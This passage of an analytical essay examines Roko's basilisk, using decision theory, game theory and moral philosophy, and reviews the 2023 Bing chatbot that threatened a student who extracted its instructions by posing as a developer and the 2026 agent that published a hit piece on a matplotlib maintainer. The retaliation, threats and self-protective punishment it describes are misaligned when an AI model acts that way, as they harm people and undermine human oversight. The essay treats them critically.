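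A very small doubt is enough. With Selten's profits, a rival in Kreps and Wilson's model stays out if it thinks the probability that the chain is aggressive is greater than

(1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>

where *n* is the number of towns left, including its own. In the last town the probability has to be above one half. With ten towns left, it only has to be above 1 in 1,024. If the rivals begin with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the first eleven of the twenty stay out, and the chain gets its way without a single price war.

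*The chain-store paradox revisited* (1986) makes deterrence possible in another way, by limiting what the players can observe about one another's moves. Rosenthal thought that each rival should assign a probability to every later move and act accordingly. In all these accounts, a rival stays out of the market because of what it believes the chain will do next.

An AI in 2052 might well have a reason to punish someone as an example to others. It may need engineers, officials and other AIs to cooperate with it for decades, and they may not know how ruthless it is. Securing their cooperation this way would contradict the premise that punishment improves no other result. The AI would be making the threat itself, to people who are alive and can still choose. But those people could not go back and donate in 2026, so the threat would not hasten the AI's creation.

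Clara would also be a strange example to choose. Nearly everyone alive in 2026 failed to fund the project. If the AI punishes people for that, most people over 40 in 2052 will expect punishment even if they obey, so they will have little reason to obey and little to lose by fighting back. The AI would gain more by offering Clara a pardon in exchange for her help now. If it still wanted a public example, it could fake one, since a convincing video of a punishment would frighten people as much as a real punishment.

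Threats of punishment could speed up the creation of an AI if a different, earlier AI made them. Suppose a less powerful system in 2035 tries to get a successor built by hurting people who refuse to pay for it. Other people see this and pay, so the successor arrives sooner. The successor would still have no reason of its own to punish anyone who had refused.

### Opponents who are still dangerous

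The AI might want to remove people who could harm it. If an engineer tried to sabotage it in 2049 and still has the passwords, the AI would have an obvious reason to lock him up in 2052. His file would be useful as evidence of what he might do next.

A commenter on LessWrong's page argued in 2019 that the basilisk is hard to avoid even without the puzzle about time. The commenter supposes that self-driving cars would halve the 1.25 million annual road deaths, saving more than 600,000 lives a year, but that some people oppose them. The commenter then asks why a utilitarian AI would not kill 100,000 of these opponents a year, if doing so still saved about 500,000 lives on balance.

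The calculation justifies killing the opponents only if the AI has no better way to get the cars on the road. An AI that could kill 100,000 people a year and remain in charge could presumably overrule them instead. Even if the calculation did justify killing them, the AI would be acting because of the trouble they were about to cause.

That isn't punishment for the past, because the AI would choose people by the threat they pose now. It would leave Clara alone if she had come to like the AI since 2026, or if she was a harmless woman of 66. It would act against a man who had given his life savings to the project and later turned against it. It would also have no reason to make anyone suffer, because a locked door or a canceled password would be enough to stop them.

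The prospect of the AI removing its enemies would not have raised much money either. Someone who foresaw it in 2026 would have a reason not to be a dangerous enemy in 2052, but she could make sure of that in 2051 without giving any money. The AI itself would again be making the threat, to people who might still act against it.

### Punishment for its own sake

An AI might also punish Clara because it thought she deserved it. This would contradict the premise that the AI cares only about results, unless the AI counted her suffering as a good result in itself.

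Immanuel Kant gave the most famous example of this view in 1797. He imagined the people of an island agreeing to break up their society and scatter across the world, and wrote that they must first execute the last murderer in their prison. The execution cannot deter anyone on the island, because the society will no longer exist, but Kant thought the murderer deserved it and that the people would share his guilt if they let him go.

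Hobbes had taken the opposite view in *Leviathan* more than a century earlier. He thought that revenge that ignored future benefit was only "glorying in the hurt of another" and served no purpose. A follower of Hobbes would let Kant's murderer go, unless the murderer was likely to kill again wherever he went. An AI that agreed with Hobbes would have no reason to punish Clara for what her file records, but one that agreed with Kant could consistently do so even though it could not change the past.

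However, Kant's reasoning would give the AI little reason to punish Clara. He was writing about murder, and he thought that a penalty should match its crime. Clara declined to give money to strangers, which even a strict follower of Kant would struggle to call a crime, let alone one that deserved torture. For Kant's reasoning to support the basilisk's punishment, the AI would have to value its own existence so highly that it saw failing to help create it as a terrible wrong, and anyone making this argument would have to explain how the AI came to have such an unusual value.

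An AI that punished people because they deserved it would not be carrying out a threat. Kant's islanders would execute the murderer even if nobody knew they executed murderers. Such an AI could have hastened its own creation only if people in 2026 already expected it to have these values, which would also have given them an excellent reason to stop anyone from building it.

### A threat made by the builders

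Suppose the email Clara received in March 2026 had ended with a warning that the engineers' AI would find and punish everyone who got the email and did not pay. The engineers say they are writing this rule into the AI now.

Of the four reasons, only this one could clearly have hastened the AI's creation. Clara can read the threat before she decides whether to pay. If she pays because of it, the causes run forward in time, from the engineers to the email to her payment. In 2052 the AI punishes people because of the rule, whether or not this does any good, so the premise that it chooses only by results no longer applies.

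The engineers, not the AI, are making the threat. They are demanding money and promising that something terrible will happen to anyone who refuses, which is extortion even if the harm would come much later. Roko's mob with pitchforks could find them, and Clara could call the police, who can arrest engineers in 2026 but can't arrest an AI that does not exist.

The incentive objection applies to the engineers in 2049 as fully as it does to the AI in 2052, unless they have somehow made it impossible for themselves or their successors to change the code. By 2049 they have spent the donations and are about to switch on a machine that will torture a large number of people. They would lose nothing by deleting the rule, while keeping it would raise no more money and might send them to prison.

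They would also have to convince Clara of this. She would need to believe that the rule was real, that it would survive more than twenty years of rewriting, and that this project, rather than one of its competitors, would succeed. Game theorists have found that in one version of the chain-store game, the chain's commitment is useless if there is a small chance that rivals will misread it.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a related difficulty in 1978, writing about nuclear deterrence. In his example, a leader can prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, and retaliating would kill huge numbers of innocent people. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would do great harm and no good. It seems right to form the intention, because it will probably prevent the attack, but it would be wrong to act on it. Kavka argued that a rational and thoroughly good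 leader could not form the intention, because she would know that she had conclusive reasons not to carry it out, and that she would have to make herself a worse person before she could protect her people this way.

The engineers can avoid corrupting themselves by building a morally worse machine. A thoroughly good AI would be in the same position as Kavka's leader, and nobody who understood it would fear it. To make the threat believable, the engineers have to build an AI that will hurt people even when it has every moral reason not to. Such an AI is possible, but it would not be the benevolent one Roko described.

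Warren Quinn argued in 1985 that the right to punish comes from the right to threaten, which bears on whether the engineers would have any right to do this. He imagined machines that people could switch on in advance to detect wrongdoers and punish them automatically. If people may protect themselves by setting up such machines, he thought, they may also threaten similar punishments and carry them out themselves.

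The AI with the built-in rule is much like one of Quinn's machines. But Quinn was defending people's right to protect themselves from wrongs such as assault, and Clara does not wrong the engineers by keeping her money. His argument also depends on the threat being in place before the offense. If the engineers added the rule in 2040, it would come too late to affect what Clara did in 2026 or to justify punishing her for it.

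### Whether a benevolent AI would do it

Roko's AI is supposed to be benevolent. LessWrong's page quotes him calling its punishments "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

Around 60 million people die each year, so a benevolent AI that could prevent all of those deaths would save about 160,000 lives by arriving one day earlier. If a threat against a thousand donors brought its arrival forward by a day, a utilitarian might think that the lives saved justified the suffering of the few who still refused to donate.

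That is a reason to want the threat to exist in 2026. By 2052 those 160,000 people have either lived or died, and punishing Clara will not save any of them. A utilitarian AI, which judges each action by its results, would find no benefit in punishing her. It would have less reason to do so than an AI that did not care about people at all, because it would count her suffering as a loss as well as the electricity.

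Yudkowsky thought it obvious that no AI based on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition would ever torture people for having heard Roko's idea. According to LessWrong's page, he also objected to calling the basilisk either "friendly" or "utilitarian", because torture and blackmail go against common human values.

This works better against "friendly" than against "utilitarian". Maximizing utility can mean doing things that most people find horrible, which was Roko's complaint. It is also hard to be sure what coherent extrapolated volition would require, since Yudkowsky described it only informally and nobody can run it. Many people want criminals to suffer, and some might still want that if they knew more and thought more clearly.

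But wanting a murderer to suffer is very different from wanting the same for someone who ignored a fundraising email, as almost everybody did. An AI that acted on humanity's considered wishes would be acting largely on the wishes of the people it was supposed to punish, and it's hard to imagine them wanting to be punished.

### A chatbot that threatened a student

These arguments are about AIs that choose their actions for reasons. Some AI systems have already used public information against named people, but it is unclear whether they had reasons in this sense.

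In February 2023 Microsoft gave some users early access to a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Marvin von Hagen, a student from Germany, got it to reveal its confidential instructions by claiming to be one of its developers, then posted them on Twitter. A few days later he asked the chatbot what it knew and thought about him, and whether protecting its rules from him was more important than not harming him.

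Willison's *Bing* (2023) reproduces the answer. The chatbot searched the web for von Hagen's name, listed his university and his number of Twitter followers, and called him a potential threat. It said that its rules were more important than not harming him, that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first", and that it would report him to the authorities if he hacked it again. Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023) quotes a similar answer with different wording, so he may have received more than one.

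The chatbot did nothing to von Hagen. He told Time that he did not feel at risk, because the tool could do so little.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* offered two explanations for strange answers in general. Conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and it sometimes copied the user's tone. The first explanation doesn't fit this case very well, because von Hagen's message reads like the start of a conversation. The second is more plausible, because he had presented the chatbot with a conflict between the two of them and asked it to choose a side, which invites the sort of answer it gave.

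Another theory came from Willison, who suspected that Microsoft had relied mainly on written instructions and skipped the training with human feedback that had made ChatGPT better behaved. He described a different odd conversation as the work of a program that predicts the next words and has absorbed too much bad science fiction. He was guessing from outside Microsoft, but his explanation would account for the threats to von Hagen equally well.

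### An agent that attacked a programmer

Three years later, an AI agent did more than make threats. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the library, rejected the change because the team wanted a human involved in every new contribution and he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from.

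The agent responded with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The agent had gone through his earlier contributions and used them to portray him as a hypocrite, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. The post persuaded some people. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side.

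The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the owner came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a "social experiment". The Shamblog's later post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces the owner's statement. The owner claimed to have sent the agent mostly very short messages, including an instruction to answer people without asking first, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. After the complaints began, the owner told the agent to be more professional but kept it running for six days after the attack.

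The agent took its personality from a text file that described it as a "scientific programming God". The file contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and its owner did not know when the line about not backing down had appeared.

Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 percent chance that its owner directed the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He favored the first explanation because the agent had been active for 59 hours without a break and had researched and written its long posts faster than a person could. But nobody could check the owner's identity or story, and the only records of the agent's activity were public ones. 404 Media was more skeptical about such agents in general in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With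 AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. It pointed to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where much of the interesting behavior was clearly the work of humans.

Shambaugh thought it made little practical difference whether the owner ordered the attack or the agent acted alone, since easy, untraceable harassment is a problem either way. But it matters to the basilisk argument. If the owner ordered the attack, a person used a machine to pursue a grudge, as people have done with printing presses. If the agent acted alone, it retaliated against someone without being told to.

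### Habits and strategies

If Shambaugh's favored explanation is right, the agent didn't need to calculate that attacking him would be useful. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of angry replies to rejection, and a few lines about standing firm may have been enough to make the agent write one.

This is a gap in the incentive objection, which assumes an AI that chooses its actions only for their results. An AI with a learned habit of retaliating might hurt Clara in 2052 even if it gained nothing. Greater intelligence might remove the habit or make it more dangerous, and we can't tell which from two cases involving much weaker systems.

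But neither system was trying to influence the past. The chatbot warned von Hagen about what would happen if he hacked it again. The agent attacked Shambaugh over a decision he could still reverse, and he took the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. Both were also reacting to something done to them within the past few days, rather than looking for people who had failed to help create them.

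A habit like this could not have hastened an AI's creation unless people in 2026 knew that the AI would have the habit and what would trigger it. The agent's owner did not expect the attack, despite having access to the personality file. People who have only heard of a future AI know far less. Clara can't rule out that it will ignore everyone who refused to donate and attack a donor who once made a rude remark about its code.

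A future AI might also imitate the basilisk because its training data contains so many retellings of the story. In that case, Roko's 2010 post would help cause a punishment in 2052, and causation would still run forward in time. The AI would not be trying to bring about its own creation, and whether a donation protected Clara would depend on which version of the story the AI had learned.

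## Whether prediction can replace backward causation

In the incentive objection, the AI decides on each punishment separately. The best reply is that the AI should instead choose a general rule, because people in 2026 may have predicted which rule it would follow and acted accordingly. That reply relies on a puzzle about a man who must decide whether to pay for help he has already received.

### A promise made in the desert

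In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. A stranger stops, and Parfit promises a large reward for a ride home, which he can't pay until they arrive. He never does anything he believes will be worse for him, and a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would break the promise. The stranger can tell, so Parfit spends the night in the desert.

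He can't escape just by deciding to keep his word because, Parfit argues, nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. To escape, he would have to be a different sort of person, one who keeps promises even when keeping them is worse for him.

Decision theorists call this case Parfit's hitchhiker. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a version in which the hitchhiker is dying and would lose the equivalent of $1,000,000 if left behind. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town, and she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. If he is someone who will pay, she takes him 99 times in 100, so his average gain over being left behind is 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000), or $989,010. If he is someone who won't pay, she takes him only when she misreads him, so his average gain is 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000.

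Even if the driver were much worse at reading people, paying would still be the better rule with these sums, as long as she was right more than about 50.03 percent of the time. LessWrong's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* likewise notes that the problem arises even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces.

A follower of CDT would not pay once he reached town, because nothing he did there could put him back in the desert. The driver foresees this and leaves him to die. A follower of a policy-based theory would pay, even though he was already safe.

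### The AI as the hitchhiker

A defender of the basilisk can put the AI in the hitchhiker's place and the people who might help create it in the driver's.

| | Parfit's hitchhiker | The basilisk |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent wants | A ride to town | To exist, or to exist sooner |
| What it has to do afterward | Pay $1,000 | Use resources to punish people who refused |
| What it gains by doing so then | Nothing | Nothing |
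| Who has to foresee it | The driver, who can see his face | People in 2026, before the AI exists |

Under CDT, the AI should leave Clara alone, just as the hitchhiker should keep his money. Under a policy-based theory, the AI should instead compare a rule of punishing with a rule of forgiving. If people can foresee which rule it will follow, an AI that punishes may come into existence earlier than one that forgives. The AI should punish if it gains more from existing earlier than it loses by punishing.

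This advice involves no backward causation. *Functional Decision Theory* compares an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure the other does too, because they are doing the same sum. No signal has passed between them. Fiona, the paper's imaginary follower of the theory who refuses to pay blackmailers, accepts that information cannot travel back in time. She thinks it is a mistake to imagine acting differently without also imagining that a good predictor would have predicted differently.

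*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that the predictor and the agent can use different decision procedures, as long as the agent's procedure is an input to the predictor's. The driver gets this input from the hitchhiker's face and voice. For the basilisk to work, the AI's decision procedure would have to be an input to Clara's decision in March 2026.

The cases also differ because the hitchhiker pays someone who helped him, whereas the AI punishes people who did not help. Clara is like a driver who went past without stopping, and the AI is like a hitchhiker who got to town in another car. A policy-based theory could still favor punishing her, because a rule of punishing drivers who don't stop might have persuaded others to stop. But the closest match to the hitchhiker would be an AI that rewarded its donors after it no longer needed them. The same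 reasoning would support rewarding them, and the same records would help the AI find them.

Threats also take more resources to carry out when they fail. The hitchhiker pays only if he gets his ride, whereas an AI that makes a threat has to punish only the people the threat didn't work on. The basilisk's threat has worked on almost nobody, so an AI that kept to its rule would have to punish a very large number of people.

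### Two transparent boxes

The person in Newcomb's problem doesn't know what is in the opaque box, but the AI can see that it already exists. The philosopher Gary Drescher devised a version of the problem that matches the AI's situation more closely. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the second box only if she expects that you would leave the $1,000 behind if you saw both boxes full. If you see the million there, should you take the $1,000 as well?

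Most people say yes, which is also CDT's answer, but Fiona leaves the $1,000. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and that anyone who finds the second box empty takes the $1,000. Someone who would leave the $1,000 when the second box is full gets the million 99 percent of the time and $1,000 otherwise, an average of $990,010. Someone who would take both averages $11,000, because the predictor usually leaves the second box empty.

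The AI's existence corresponds to the visible million, and what it would save by leaving Clara alone corresponds to the $1,000. The AI can be certain that it exists and still compare a rule of punishing with a rule of forgiving. It thinks that if it were the kind of AI that forgives, it would probably have been created later or not at all.

*Functional Decision Theory* argues that leaving the $1,000 is exactly equivalent to paying the driver. Some philosophers would nevertheless pay the driver and take both boxes. The paper suggests that they may be influenced by how the two stories are told, or by the thought that refusing to pay the driver would betray someone who saved your life. If people favor paying because they feel they owe it to the driver, their intuition doesn't help a defender of the basilisk, because punishing Clara repays nobody.

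Fiona can also learn from the full box what the predictor expected of her, but the AI can learn very little from its own existence about what people expected in 2026. Companies build AI systems to make money and would do so whether or not anyone feared punishment.

### What a rule of punishing is worth

The value to the AI of a rule of punishing, compared with a rule of forgiving, is:

value = *d* × *e* × *V* − *c*

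Here *d* is tracking, or how much people's expectation of punishment depends on what the AI will actually do. It equals the chance that people expect punishment if the AI will punish, minus the chance that they expect it if the AI will forgive. *e* is the chance that expecting punishment leads people to hasten the AI's creation, *V* is the value to the AI of being created sooner, and *c* is the value it loses by carrying out the punishments.

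Suppose people would expect punishment with probability 0.95 from an AI that will punish and 0.05 from one that will forgive. The first AI gains 0.95 × *e* × *V* from their fear and loses *c* by punishing. The second gains 0.05 × *e* × *V* from people who fear it by mistake, and loses nothing. The first therefore gains 0.90 × *e* × *V* − *c* more than the second, so *d* is 0.9.

The table uses *e* = 0.1, *V* = 100 and *c* = 1.

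| Chance that people expect punishment if the AI will punish | If it will forgive | Tracking (*d*) | Value of punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.9 | 8 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | −1 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | −1 |

In the third row nearly everyone is afraid, and the AI gains 9 units from their fear whether or not it punishes anyone. Punishing people just reduces its total by 1 unit. A frightened public therefore gives the AI no reason to punish, unless people would have been less afraid of an AI that was going to forgive them.

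Punishing breaks even when *d* equals *c* / (*e* × *V*), which is 0.1 with these numbers. If the AI were so powerful that *c* was only 0.001, the break-even point would fall to 0.0001. This is a weakness in the incentive objection, because even very slight tracking could justify punishment when *c* is that small.

But *c* covers every loss from punishing people, and a benevolent AI would count their suffering as a loss. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong post that takes the threat seriously, raises the possibility that a friendlier superintelligence elsewhere in the universe might attack an AI for torturing people. Even a tiny risk of that could matter if the expected benefit were also tiny, though the post says the benefit could plausibly be larger. It also suggests that the AI could save resources by punishing only in a few randomly chosen cases. That would reduce *c*, but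 it would also weaken the threat to each person, and so reduce *e*.

*e* can also be negative. Roko advised against building an AI that would do this, and if most people who foresaw the punishments followed his advice, their fear would delay the AI. With *e* at −0.1, a *d* of 0.9 gives a value of −10. When *e* is negative, better tracking gives the AI a stronger reason to forgive, because people who could foresee forgiveness would be less likely to oppose the AI.

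An AI's own engineers are the people most likely to foresee its conduct. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes hypothetical programmers who know an AI so well that they can predict with 90 percent accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. If they could predict punishments equally well, *d* would be 0.8. But engineers who foresaw that their AI would torture people could rewrite it or stop building it, so the group with the highest *d* is also the group most able to make *e* negative.

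### Fear that goes with punishment but does not track it

Fear and punishment could be correlated even if *d* were zero. *Functional Decision Theory* describes an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smokers there usually get cancer, but quitting would not prevent it. Fiona leaves the $1,000 in the transparent box because the predictor examines how she decides, but she would smoke in that world because the lesion doesn't depend on how she decides.

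Roko's post could be a common cause, like the lesion. It frightened some readers in 2010, and its many retellings might also give a future AI that learned from them a habit of punishing people. Possible futures with more retellings might then have both more frightened donors and more AIs that punish people. But if one of those AIs decided in 2052 to spare everyone, readers would have been just as frightened, because the story that frightened them would have been the same.

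### What the archive changes

Better records can lower *c* by making people easier to find. They might also raise *e* slightly, since someone who already expects punishment will take it more seriously if she knows her emails will survive. But they don't change *d*.

With a perfect archive, the AI could learn everything about Clara in March 2026, but this would not help Clara learn anything about the AI. Similarly, suppose the hitchhiker has a complete biography of the driver, so he knows whether she has helped other people and what she will do with his $1,000. She still has to judge from his face whether to trust him.

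For some AIs, records would remove a reason to punish. Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news. An AI that followed it and had no records might count its own decision to punish as good news, because the decision would be evidence that people had expected punishment and given money. Once the AI has read their bank statements, it already knows who gave, so its decision is no longer evidence of that. Likewise, a hitchhiker who follows evidential decision theory refuses to pay the driver who rescued him from the desert, because once he is in town he already knows that he has been rescued.

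Records can add evidence about who thought about the AI and what they expected of it, so the AI's rule can depend on that evidence. For example, the rule could be "punish people who correctly foresaw this rule and refused anyway", which amounts to using a separate value of *d* for each person.

This rule would probably protect Clara. If her messages show that she thought the basilisk was nonsense, she would have thought so whatever the AI was going to do. Her *d* is then zero, and punishing her is worth −*c*. The archive might also show that *d* is zero for nearly everyone else, including people who were terrified by a popular article. An AI that used this rule could therefore have a reason to leave most people alone.

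### Why Yudkowsky thinks humans know too little

In the 2014 statement reproduced on LessWrong's page, Yudkowsky accepted that a policy-based theory might answer the incentive objection. He had stated the objection in terms of CDT, and he pointed out that other theories also reject CDT's advice in the prisoner's dilemma.

In this game, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version on LessWrong's page, they get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two followers of CDT both defect and get $1 each. Two players who follow Yudkowsky's theory and know each other's source code can each see that the other will cooperate only with someone who cooperates in return, so they both cooperate and get $10 each.

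However, each player would do best by convincing the other that she will cooperate and then defecting. A player therefore needs to know a lot about her opponent before she can safely cooperate. Yudkowsky argued that the basilisk has the same problem. For the AI, defecting means letting people believe in the punishment and then not carrying it out. Clara has a reason to take the threat seriously only if she can rule this out. Yudkowsky thought that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to rule it out, even if they wanted to be blackmailed.

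His two points support each other. If Clara knows too little about the AI to tell a real threat from a bluff, *d* is zero for her, so bluffing brings in just as much money as punishing and costs less. A person could give the AI a reason to punish her only by working hard to understand it, and Yudkowsky asked why anybody would do that.

He was reporting his understanding at the time, not a proof. He also said he knew of other obstacles but would not describe them, in case his argument had a flaw and somebody found a way around them, so nobody else can evaluate them. He allowed that two AIs with very detailed knowledge of each other might overcome the problem, so his argument depends on human ignorance and doesn't show that such threats are impossible.

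### Whether understanding the argument is enough

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* replies that Clara doesn't need to understand the whole AI to predict whether it will punish her. According to the post, that decision depends only on the short argument for the basilisk, which humans can follow, so anyone who has worked through the argument has modeled the relevant part of the AI.

The reply is partly right. The driver doesn't need to know the hitchhiker's childhood memories to tell whether he will pay, and you can predict what a calculator will display without understanding its circuits. But you do need to know that it is a working calculator and what sum someone typed in.

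A commenter on the post suggests studying whether a computer program could fall victim to this kind of blackmail, because its reasoning would be fully explicit. The same approach can test the claim about simplicity. Two short programs could both work through the basilisk argument and conclude "punish", after which the first punishes people and the second stores the conclusion in a file and does nothing. If Clara has only followed the argument, she expects the same thing from both programs, so her *d* is zero. If she could read the last line of each program, as Alice can read Bob's code, her *d* would be 1. That line is very simple, but she can't work it out from the argument.

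The post already describes something like the second program, an AI that thinks through the argument in an isolated part of its mind and then ignores the result. According to the post, a policy-based theory implies that if the AI could reasonably ignore the argument, the argument was never sound and the person who believed it made a mistake.

That may be true, but then Clara has to know whether the argument is sound for the particular AI that people will build. This depends on what the AI values, which decision theory it follows, and how well people in 2026 could foresee its choices. The argument assumes answers to these questions, so she can't use it to find them. The post also accepts that when humans and AIs ask whether punishing people would be worthwhile, "no" might confirm itself just as "yes" would. If either answer could confirm itself, thinking harder about the question won't tell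 her which one a real AI will reach.

The post cites the large number of people deeply disturbed by the basilisk as evidence for "yes", but gives no figures. Even if there are many, their distress would at most show that expecting punishment can move people to act, which concerns *e*. It would not show that they could tell a punishing AI from a forgiving one.

### Whether an AI would rewrite itself to punish people

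The AI discussed so far has followed a policy-based theory from the beginning. Engineers might instead build one that follows causal decision theory. That AI could later change its own code, but only puzzles that begin after the change would give it a reason to do so.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* shows why. Suppose a CDT agent knows that it will soon play the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Before the copying, it has a good reason to rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will do well. If it misses this chance, it can still rewrite itself after the copying but before the game. It now sees no reason to, because it can no longer causally influence the copy, even though its goals and decision theory are the same as before.

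The retro blackmail problem applies this to predictions. A researcher has an AI's original source code and can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. Before he decides, the AI can rewrite itself so that it will never pay.

The AI would clearly do better if it were the kind that takes this chance to adopt a rule against paying, because the researcher would foresee the change from its original code and leave it alone. But a CDT agent assumes that its present choice cannot affect his prediction. It refuses the rewrite because, if he is going to release the virus anyway, the rule would turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. Under some assumptions, it would pay $49 million to stop somebody else from installing the rule.

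An AI switched on in 2050 would be in the same position toward people in 2026. If it follows CDT, it regards their expectations as fixed. It might rewrite itself to punish anyone who acts against it from 2050 onward, since a reputation for doing so could help it, but it would have no reason to add a rule for punishing people who ignored a fundraising email in 2026.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* discusses a similar objection from another LessWrong user, who argued that a likely future AI would care only about effects in its own future. The post answers that a class of possible AIs might benefit from a rule of punishing, because more possible worlds would then contain one of them. But an AI would count this as a benefit only if it already cared about non-causal dependences. A CDT agent does not care about them, and greater intelligence alone would not change that.

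The basilisk therefore requires an AI that takes such dependences into account from the moment it first runs. Its builders would have to design it to reason that way, or its training would have to produce that reasoning by accident.

### Whether carrying out a useful threat is rational

Parfit argued that a theory of self-interest can consistently imply both that the hitchhiker should become trustworthy and that handing over the money is irrational. He did not think his hitchhiker example showed that paying is rational.

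To show that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, Parfit described a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational, even though what the man does under its influence is crazy. Parfit called this "rational irrationality".

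The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, holding that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is in the agent's interest to have. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replied by adding a detail to the robbery. The robber already knows that the drug works, so the man doesn't need to do anything crazy to convince him. While he is insane, the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to keep them. Parfit found it hard to believe that this useless act is rational, as Gauthier's view implies, just because it comes from a useful disposition.

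Parfit also thought timing mattered. Being trustworthy helps people while they are negotiating an agreement, but it may no longer help them when the time comes to pay. He admitted that it makes some sense to keep a promise out of commitment, but thought it made little sense to treat threats the same way. His example was a man who keeps ignoring threats because the habit once saved his life, even though it will now kill him. The same point applies to an AI that keeps carrying out threats. A disposition to punish could have helped the AI only before it existed, and by 2052 the disposition has only drawbacks.

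On Parfit's view, then, the AI should get rid of the disposition in 2050 if it can. *Functional Decision Theory* disagrees. It judges a decision theory by how well its followers do overall, and claims that Fiona would never want to switch theories partway through a problem, because someone who could foresee the switch would treat her worse from the start. Neither view shows what a real AI would do. If Parfit is right but the AI can't change itself, it will punish people irrationally.

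A practical difficulty may matter more than this dispute. An agent using functional decision theory has to imagine a different decision along with everything that depends on it, but the theory has no general method for finding out what depends on a decision. *Functional Decision Theory* assumes that the agent already has a diagram of these dependencies, and says that working them out from evidence is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

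The diagram is easy to draw for a driver looking at a hitchhiker's face, or for Alice reading Bob's code. An AI in 2052 would have to decide whether to draw a line from its own decision to the email Clara sent in 2026. Even with every word she wrote that year, it might still find nothing to justify the line.

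## Whether anyone today has a reason to comply

The email asking Clara for money arrives in March 2026, and she has to decide then whether to pay, even if philosophers haven't settled how an AI in 2052 ought to reason.

### What a donation would buy

Suppose the email asks for $5,000. Let *p* be the chance that, within Clara's lifetime, this project builds an AI that punishes people for having refused. Suppose also that the AI would flag her with probability 0.95 if she refuses and 0.05 if she gives, as in the earlier example. If *L* is how bad the punishment would be for her, measured in dollars, she does better by giving when:

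*p* × (0.95 − 0.05) × *L* > $5,000

On the earlier assumptions, she has about a 47 percent chance of being alive when the AI arrives. If there is a one in 10 chance that it comes from this project rather than a rival, and a one in 10,000 chance that it would punish people for old refusals, then *p* is 4.7 in a million. To give her a reason to comply, the punishment would have to be as bad for her as losing about $1.2 billion.

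Many people would think years of torture worse than that. But the one in 10,000 is invented, and nobody knows how to estimate the real number. At one in a billion, the figure rises to almost $120 trillion, so the answer depends almost entirely on which number is used.

The comparison also leaves out the harm to other people. Suppose the AI would punish a million people, and Clara's $5,000 raises its chance of existing by one in a billion. Her donation then adds 0.001 victims on average and lowers her own chance of punishment by about 4 in a million. The harm to others is more than 200 times her own benefit, so she should refuse unless she cares very little about strangers. If her money would make no difference, giving it harms no one, but then the AI had no reason to want it.

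A defender of the basilisk could answer that Roko's AI would also save millions of lives. Saving those lives would be a reason to donate even if the AI threatened nobody.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as though God exists. If God exists, believers gain eternal happiness, and if not, they lose only a few pleasures. Any chance above zero, multiplied by an infinite reward, outweighs a finite loss.

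A modern puzzle called Pascal's mugging makes this reasoning look foolish. An unarmed man asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a fortune. Pascal thinks he is almost certainly lying, so the man raises his offer until it outweighs Pascal's doubts. If Pascal goes by expected value and puts no limit on how much a reward can be worth to him, anyone can get his wallet by promising a large enough reward.

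The basilisk resembles both cases, because whoever tells the story can make the punishment as terrible as they like. Many LessWrong users dismiss it for that reason. One user who takes the threat seriously replies that the AI is much less remote than the mugger's fortune, because it would arise on the same planet as the people it threatens, perhaps within a few decades, and from causes they can affect.

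This is a good reply, and the record-based version strengthens it. An AI that tortures copies could keep them running for millions of years, but an AI that punishes Clara herself can do so only until she dies, which limits *L* unless the AI can extend her life. If *L* is limited, a low enough *p* is a sufficient reason not to comply. Clara's decision is then much like deciding whether to insure against an unlikely disaster, though she has far worse information.

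People can also decide not to build the AI, whereas Pascal could not affect whether God exists. Defector objects that the basilisk treats the future as already fixed, and so ignores the possibility that humans will collectively refuse to allow such a technology. Clara can't bring about that refusal by herself, and companies are building advanced AI for profit whatever she does. But those companies don't need her $5,000, or a threat to make her give it.

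### AIs that punish people who helped

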